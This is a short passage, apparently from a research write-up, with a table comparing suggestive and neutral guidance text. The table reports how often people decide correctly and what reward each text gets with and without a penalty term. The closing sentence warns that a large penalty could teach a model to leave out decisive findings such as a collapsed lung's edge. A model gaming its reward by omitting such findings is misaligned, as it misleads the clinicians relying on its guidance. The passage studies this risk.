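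| | Correct with case and guidance | Correct with guidance alone | Reward, no penalty | Reward, $\mu=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive text | 70% | 68% | −0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral text | 65% | 52% | −0.43 | −0.10 |

Adding the penalty changes which text gets the higher reward, from the suggestive one to the neutral one, although slightly fewer people decide correctly with the neutral text. Nobody has yet tested this reward on guidance. It would require a second set of human decisions, from people who see only the text. The penalty would also have to be small, because a large one would teach the model to leave out decisive findings such as the edge of a collapsed lung.
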